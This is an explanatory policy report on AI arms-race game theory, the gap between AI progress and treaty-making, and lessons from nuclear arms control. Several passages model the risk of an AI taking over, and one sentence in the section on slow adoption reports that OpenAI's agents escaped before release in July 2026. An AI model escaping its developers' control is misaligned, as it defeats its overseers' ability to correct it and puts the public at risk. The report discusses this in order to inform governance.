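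*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, finding that greater danger doesn't deter a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It also finds that greater danger enlarges what it calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. As the small model shows, this is possible because a state that holds back while its rival races still faces the risk that the rival's AI will take over, so holding back makes it only a little safer. Katzke and Futerman also assume a decisive prize, but they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. When they include the risk of a rival's attack and the other dangers of racing, a state would race only if it expected its rival to.

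All these models treat the two sides as equals, although the United States is months ahead. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find four "worlds", three of which resemble the cases in the table. In the fourth, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, only the winner gains, and both states consider catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good. By the paper's formulas, the leader does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard does best to race, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It would hold back only if it considered catastrophe more than about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. An agreement that satisfies the United States could therefore leave China strongly tempted to cheat,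 even if both governments feared catastrophe equally.

### When one side doubts the danger

States may well differ in how much they fear AI takeover. Suppose State A believes the middle row of the table (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5), while State B believes the top row (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3). B expects 1.2 from racing alone, so it races whatever A does. A would have held back with a partner it trusted, but it knows B will race and expects 0.5 from racing too, against 0.3 from holding back, so one state's doubt is enough to make both race. If A were more frightened and believed the bottom row, it would hold back regardless, and B would race alone. A's caution would lower the risk a little but produce no agreement.

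Even if states A and B both fear AI takeover, A will race if it thinks B doesn't share that fear, and B will then have to race as well. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller makes a related point about attacks on AI projects. Stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, so a disarming strike that is technically impossible could still start a war if a rival feared it.

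Persuading governments about the risk and assuring them about each other's conduct are separate tasks. If State B did not share State A's view of the danger, inspectors could confirm to B that A had stopped, but B would see this as a chance to build advanced AI first. Scientific evidence could persuade B of the danger, but the two states would then be in an assurance game, each waiting to see what the other did. Campaigners who concentrate on one task may succeed at it completely and still get no agreement.

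Roussel and colleagues think persuasion is making progress. They cite open letters by scientists, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. This is weak support for a claim about two rival governments, because most of it is American or British. A shared belief also has to last through changes of government on either side, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

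Even when everyone accepts the danger, distrust can prevent cooperation. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer one. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes them and models two companies that would each stop if the other did. Each suspects, however, that the other may be a company that will never stop. When trust is low, the companies always race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are stable. When it is high, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race for ever. At moderate levels of trust, being able to detect sooner that the other company has stopped can make things worse, because each is tempted to wait for the other and neither stops first.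 Still faster detection removes this problem.

### Racing to the Precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

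The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because cutting corners matters less when ability varies a lot. The effect of information is more surprising. With enmity at its maximum and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

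| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know they are weak take risks to compensate. When every team's ability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. Teams that know nobody's ability, including their own, have neither reason to take risks. Reducing enmity between teams also makes the race much safer. For five teams with no information about ability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer if teams know only their own ability and ability counts for much more than corner-cutting. In that case, the winner of a crowded race is rarely one of the weak teams that take risks.

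These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that a team taking every precaution faces no risk, which few researchers would say of superintelligence, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They also assume that each team chooses once and can't respond to what it learns about the others' conduct. This last assumption matters most for diplomacy, because the paper could easily be read as an argument for secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion by studying two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment. If progress stays hidden until a model's release, a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. An agreement requires teams to know about each other's conduct, so that each can make its restraint conditional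 on the other's. But it is hard to learn about a rival's conduct without also learning something about its ability, which may tempt a team to cut corners.

### Third countries and companies

With more players, each state has more rivals to trust. In the middle row of the first table, a state holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that nobody else will race. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that each rival will hold back, and each rival's choice is independent. That is enough if it has one rival, but with four, the chance that all of them hold back is 66 per cent, just below the threshold. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional countries to narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is possible.

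This problem is limited for now because the United States and China together have most of the compute. A third country could still undermine their agreement by inviting companies to build there what they may not build at home. If restraint lasted for many years, cheaper chips and better methods could also allow more states to develop frontier AI, so the agreement would probably have to include more countries.

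Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of AI development, but in the United States private companies largely decide it, and their incentives differ from a government's. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters to a company only because it ends the company's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to everyone else.

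Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether there are more or fewer companies than that critical number. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger in some conditions, though they would also concentrate power.

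A government that wants restraint needs its own industry's cooperation, and companies may have reasons to give it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and to markets that shut out non-members. This is more plausible than expecting them to give up revenue for the public good, but the standards would not by themselves stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

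### Repeated play and the missing finish line

Real governments face such choices repeatedly, and repetition is the classic solution to a prisoner's dilemma. If two players meet indefinitely and value the future enough, each can cooperate for as long as the other does and threaten to stop if it doesn't. The threat fails if both know which round is the last. Neither will cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

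In the repeated version of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, each round brings some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. Suppose accelerating would be worth 2, net of the shared cost, if AGI arrived in the current round. For cooperation to hold, the cautious pace needs to earn only about 0.1 more per round than accelerating alone would if the chance of arrival is 5 per cent per round, but 2 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Cooperation is therefore easiest while AGI seems far away, when governments feel the least need for it.

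Ash's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates the same difficulty. In the passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and that fear of retaliation keeps everyone from firing. Building a superintelligence and "firing" it would be the same act, so a country that discovered a rival's cheating too late could no longer punish it. This is a serious objection, but it applies only to cheating that stays secret until the end. A country that detects the project halfway through still has time to respond.

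In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. In his game-theory models of the United States and China, repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as does the possibility of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

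Critics of all these models object that AI progress has no finish line. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate AI races between the United States and China, and *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) compares the competition to an event with several disciplines. If they are right, reaching a milestone first is worth less than most models assume. In the small model, a smaller prize lowers the threshold for restraint. But each step would probably carry less risk too, so a government could take a series of steps, each tolerable, and end up in more danger than it would have accepted all at once.

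*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line and finds the same three cases. Each of its two companies earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's do, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster is possible whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety research. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk all-out racing is no longer stable. In one example with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets a payoff of 0.3396 if the rival never slows, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races throughout. That loss of 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the leader racing, although both companies would be better off if they paced together. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But when risk grows in proportion to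 the leader's distance ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities can.

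## How fast AI changes and how fast laws and treaties are made

A treaty usually takes years to negotiate, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so its rules may cover systems that nobody uses any more. Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who helped to establish the term in a 2011 book, gave two reasons for the problem. Laws tend to assume that technology will stay as it is, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at revising them.

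The pacing problem can also delay useful technologies. Amodei points out in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. He expects AI to produce more drug candidates than that process can handle.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time its effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and it is hard to change. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it wouldn't know what to put in the law. Cars spread slowly enough for most parliaments to keep up, but suburbs had already been built around them by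 the time people understood how they affected the air and cities.

Faster procedures help with the pacing problem. To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct later. A treaty that governments signed quickly but could never amend would help with the pacing problem and make the dilemma worse.

Both difficulties appear in Amodei's account of his own company's lobbying. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but it couldn't say what form the risks would take or how to test for them. So it supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures, and did not press for binding safety standards. Some of the delay in AI regulation was therefore a choice to wait for information, and a faster Congress would not have removed it.

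### How fast AI capabilities grow

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for a task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the model to a new contractor rather than to an employee who already knows the project.

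From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Newer models have improved faster. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a jump from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. That would be a doubling every two months, but Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking it literally because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, in January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by early March she considered her software forecasts "much too conservative".

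The uncertainty is so large because METR ran short of hard tasks. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite it published in November includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results and adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The models did poorly on the tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

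The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Uncertain horizons are less of a problem for a negotiator than an uncertain growth rate would be. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, whereas an error in the growth rate makes forecasts less accurate every year.

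Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the past growth was less impressive than it looked. The relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular above 30 minutes, where the horizons of frontier models now are.

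A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark trend carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own research. Naam found that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI's performance on work inside the companies would be some 20 months behind the benchmarks if horizons double every four months, and almost three years behind if they double every seven. Naam thinks the gap is widening. If he is right, governments have more time than the benchmark trend suggests, at least for dangers that depend on long and messy work.

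### Whether progress sped up in 2026

Anthropic found a speed-up in AI progress that Epoch AI did not, although Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the jump, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A 1.4-fold change over less than a year would be easy to miss in noisy data, so METR and Epoch AI may disagree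 less than it seems.

METR guesses that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in AI R&D, though it is very unsure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will continue, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up so far were a factor of only 1.3.

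Outsiders can't do much to determine how fast AI is changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Legislators therefore have to plan for AI's rate of change without seeing most of that evidence.

### How long treaties and laws take

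The table gives the main dates for five older treaties, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the European Union's AI Act.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signature | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
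| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not in force at the end of 2025 | Over 3 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 (proposal) | June 2024 | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Ireland first proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons in 1958, seven years before the talks listed in the table began. The Montreal Protocol looks quick partly because governments had been working since 1982 on the convention it belongs to.

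Even after a law enters into force, its duties may not apply for years. The AI Act's duties apply in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of the most important. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The high-risk rules will thus apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them. The Act is also an example of the pacing problem, because the Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, so legislators had to write those rules during the negotiations.

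Suppose two governments spend three years negotiating an AI treaty, and the best model at the start has a horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 35-fold in that time, to roughly 420 hours, or ten working weeks. A 10 per cent error in that doubling time would put the increase anywhere between 26-fold and 52-fold. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold, to more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Nobody has tested models on tasks that long, and the trend may well change before then. Even a treaty as quick as the Montreal Protocol would leave time for a 12-fold increase at the slower rate and a 76-fold increase at the faster one.

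If a treaty defined dangerous AI by what the best models could do when it was signed, it would soon cover either every AI system or the wrong ones. The treaty therefore has to leave such details to separate rules that governments can revise more quickly.

### A government that acted in three days

A single government can move much faster than a treaty conference. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them, and they were available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order of the same month had called only for a "voluntary framework" for the government to see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New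 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The department could act in three days because Congress had given it the power years earlier, for other purposes. Governments can prepare for AI emergencies the same way, by passing laws before they know exactly how they will use them. The drawback is that officials then decide case by case, without standards that companies or other countries can predict. IFP fears that unprepared governments may respond to a shock with crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

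The episode is less encouraging for cooperation between rivals. Washington had authority over Anthropic but not over Moonshot or Z.ai, so the 19 days in which the two models were unavailable did not restrict Chinese developers. Such speed can help governments carry out an agreement once they have reached one.

### Legal devices that save time

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal work on AI. Lawyers could build on several ways that negotiators in other fields have found to reach agreements faster.

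One way to help treaties keep pace with AI is to split the agreement into stages. States can first join a framework convention that sets out aims and institutions, then add protocols with specific duties. Governments did this for the ozone layer, with the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. When the science became strong enough to justify limits, they already had a treaty to which they could add them.

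The Montreal Protocol also has a procedure that may suit AI better than any other. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list by an "adjustment", which binds every party about six months after official notice, without new ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, if it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Adding a new group of chemicals takes a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and the one agreed in Kigali in October 2016 took effect in January 2019. The parties to an AI treaty could adjust a ceiling on training compute in this way as better methods made it possible to train more capable systems with the same compute. But the United States and China would both hesitate to join a treaty in which others could outvote them on the ceiling. If each insisted on a veto, an adjustment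 would still avoid ratification but would be no easier to agree on than an amendment.

Treaty amendments usually need the parties' acceptance, but under tacit acceptance an amendment binds all parties after a set period unless enough of them object. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments that governments agreed on between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. The 1974 convention therefore introduced tacit acceptance for technical amendments, which take effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. After the attacks of September 2001, governments agreed on a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and under this procedure it was binding by July 2004.

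Under provisional application, states carry out a treaty before it enters into force. The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Parties to an AI agreement could use provisional application to begin exchanging warnings on the day they signed. Because a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice, few states would dismantle anything valuable while relying on it alone.

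An American president can join an international agreement more quickly through an executive agreement, which doesn't need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The president makes it under existing powers or with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in September 2016, nine months after governments had adopted it. President Trump later withdrew the United States, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. A Chinese negotiator would remember these reversals if an American president made a promise on AI without the backing of Congress.

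Most of these devices shorten the time after governments have agreed on a text. In four of the six completed cases in the table, agreeing on the text took longer than everything that followed. The chemical weapons talks lasted almost thirteen years, and ratification took another four.

### Whether procedure is what takes the time

Amodei compares political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He judges that the first policy measures are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He gives no basis for that figure, and he wrote it to promote a legislative proposal from his company. A year's delay would be very short by the standards of past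 treaties.

Amodei's advice on timing is also hard to reconcile with his forecast. He wants governments to regulate the dangers now emerging, roughly as they regulate aircraft, and to postpone stricter measures until AI looks more like nuclear material. He also thinks that a year or two more of the current trend would probably produce his "country of geniuses". If so, a law that takes several years to pass would come too late. Amodei sees this difficulty and asks governments to lay the foundations for a faster response. Without them, his proposal would suffer from the same delay he complains about.

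In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capability to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain staff, rearrange its work and decide who is liable for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement. Their argument is persuasive for jobs, schools and medicine, and it suggests that ordinary legislation may not be hopelessly late.

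Slow adoption is less reassuring about loss of control, because it gives society little protection from a system that escapes before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could also happen inside a few companies while everyone else is still adapting to earlier models.

The history of treaties suggests that governments are also slow when they don't much want an agreement. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a nuclear test ban for almost five years. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, their negotiators finished the text in under two weeks, and the US Senate approved it in September. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, experts drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in about four weeks that summer. It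 opened for signature in September, allowed states to apply it provisionally, and entered into force in October. Both agreements went through ordinary procedures, but they moved quickly because governments wanted a result more than they had before.

Both treaties followed a scare, though, and governments that wait for an AI disaster before making an agreement are assuming that people can recover from it. Both treaties also required comparatively little. The notification convention obliges a state to report an accident that could spread radiation to its neighbours. The test ban still allowed underground testing, so it needed no inspectors on anyone's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors into private factories, took seventeen years.

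## Controls on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

A treaty that takes seventeen years may still be worth having if it makes states do something they wouldn't have done otherwise. This is hard to establish because governments tend to sign treaties that require only what they already plan to do. If a state renounces a weapon it has no use for, its later compliance looks like an effect of the treaty. The evidence is better for weapons of mass destruction than for most subjects, because archives and defectors have revealed much of what rival governments were doing while they negotiated.

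### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a March report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the committee's technical advisers, who doubted that inspection alone could work. A uranium plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge intentions.

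The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all plants that did dangerous nuclear work. Anyone else's ownership of such a plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would end up with most of them if the scheme collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch altered it considerably, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, compare the versions, which differed most on these points:

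| | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does dangerous work | The Authority, including all mining and refining | The Authority, but private firms keep mining and refining | National governments, for peaceful purposes only |
| What comes first | States create the Authority, then the United States hands over its bombs and plants in phases | The Authority surveys the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits | All states destroy their bombs within three months of entry into force |
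| Punishment | Nothing automatic | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Whatever each state's own law provides |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not addressed | No veto for violators | The veto stays |

In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch defended his position on the veto by arguing that the United Nations could not wait for a long debate, because he estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Time magazine reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause was probably not worth the quarrel, because the only serious penalty for a great power was war, and a veto would not have stopped the other powers from threatening war.

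The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan put the Americans at a similar disadvantage. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, he wanted states to carry out the ban before they even considered how to check it. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether Stalin was building his own.

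In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to follow the Soviet side of the negotiations. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. The foreign minister, Molotov, then suggested adding special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed on 9 November. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Holloway thinks he wanted a respectable alternative to the American plan but not necessarily an agreement, although the cables alone might suggest that a deal was close.

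The Americans were not much more sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In July, during the talks, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

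Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a better plan would have failed, because there were more than enough obstacles. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened up a country that Stalin was determined to keep closed. American officials also had little fear of an arms race, since most of them expected to win it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet and American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the next year. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

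Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Although Gromyko had himself helped to reject the plan, Stalin's conduct supports his recollection. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. Nobody can test that, and there is less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American. Their study, which is meant to help people who will have to govern AI and other powerful technologies, suggests that a frightened government may adopt a plan that would normally look absurdly radical, but that many of the plan's supporters will leave as soon as it requires a sacrifice. Baruch's own team, for example, wanted international control only on terms that required the United States to give up very little.

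### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

Seventeen years later, in June 1963, the two governments agreed to something much smaller, a direct line between their leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to send, decode and translate. On the last day Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. The new line, a teleprinter link that gave both sides an exact text to translate, was working by the end of August 1963. The two governments first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when each wanted to be sure that the other did not misread its intentions.

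The hotline did not require either side to give up weapons or secrets. Both gave up a little more in the test ban that followed in August 1963. Negotiators had been stuck on underground explosions, which seismographs of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They left underground tests out of the ban because each side could detect all other tests from outside the other's borders.

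The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 failed to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, accepts that it did little to slow the growth of arsenals but credits it with responding to worldwide alarm about radioactive fallout. The treaty probably did curb testing in the atmosphere, which caused that fallout. An earlier informal moratorium on testing had lasted less than three years before the Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and both countries then tested heavily. After they signed the treaty, neither tested in the atmosphere again. France and China did not join and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

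### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Today nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never admitted having them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

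The gap between Kennedy's figure and today's is a poor measure of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) achieved, although people often quote the two numbers for that purpose. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, not making a forecast.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

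The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks states' declarations of their nuclear material, and most of the work resembles bookkeeping. Inspectors take the amount at the last count, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what they now find. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium), in time to respond.

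The difference is never exactly zero, because all measurements contain errors. At a large reprocessing plant, which may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone can't rule out theft at such a plant, which is why the cameras and seals matter.

A worse weakness became clear in Iraq, where inspectors correctly accounted for the declared material but missed a secret bomb programme. Iraq had joined the treaty and passed its inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a large programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of the work had gone on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved an Additional Protocol, which requires states to report much more of their nuclear activity and lets inspectors visit undeclared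 places and collect dust samples for analysis. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining it is voluntary.

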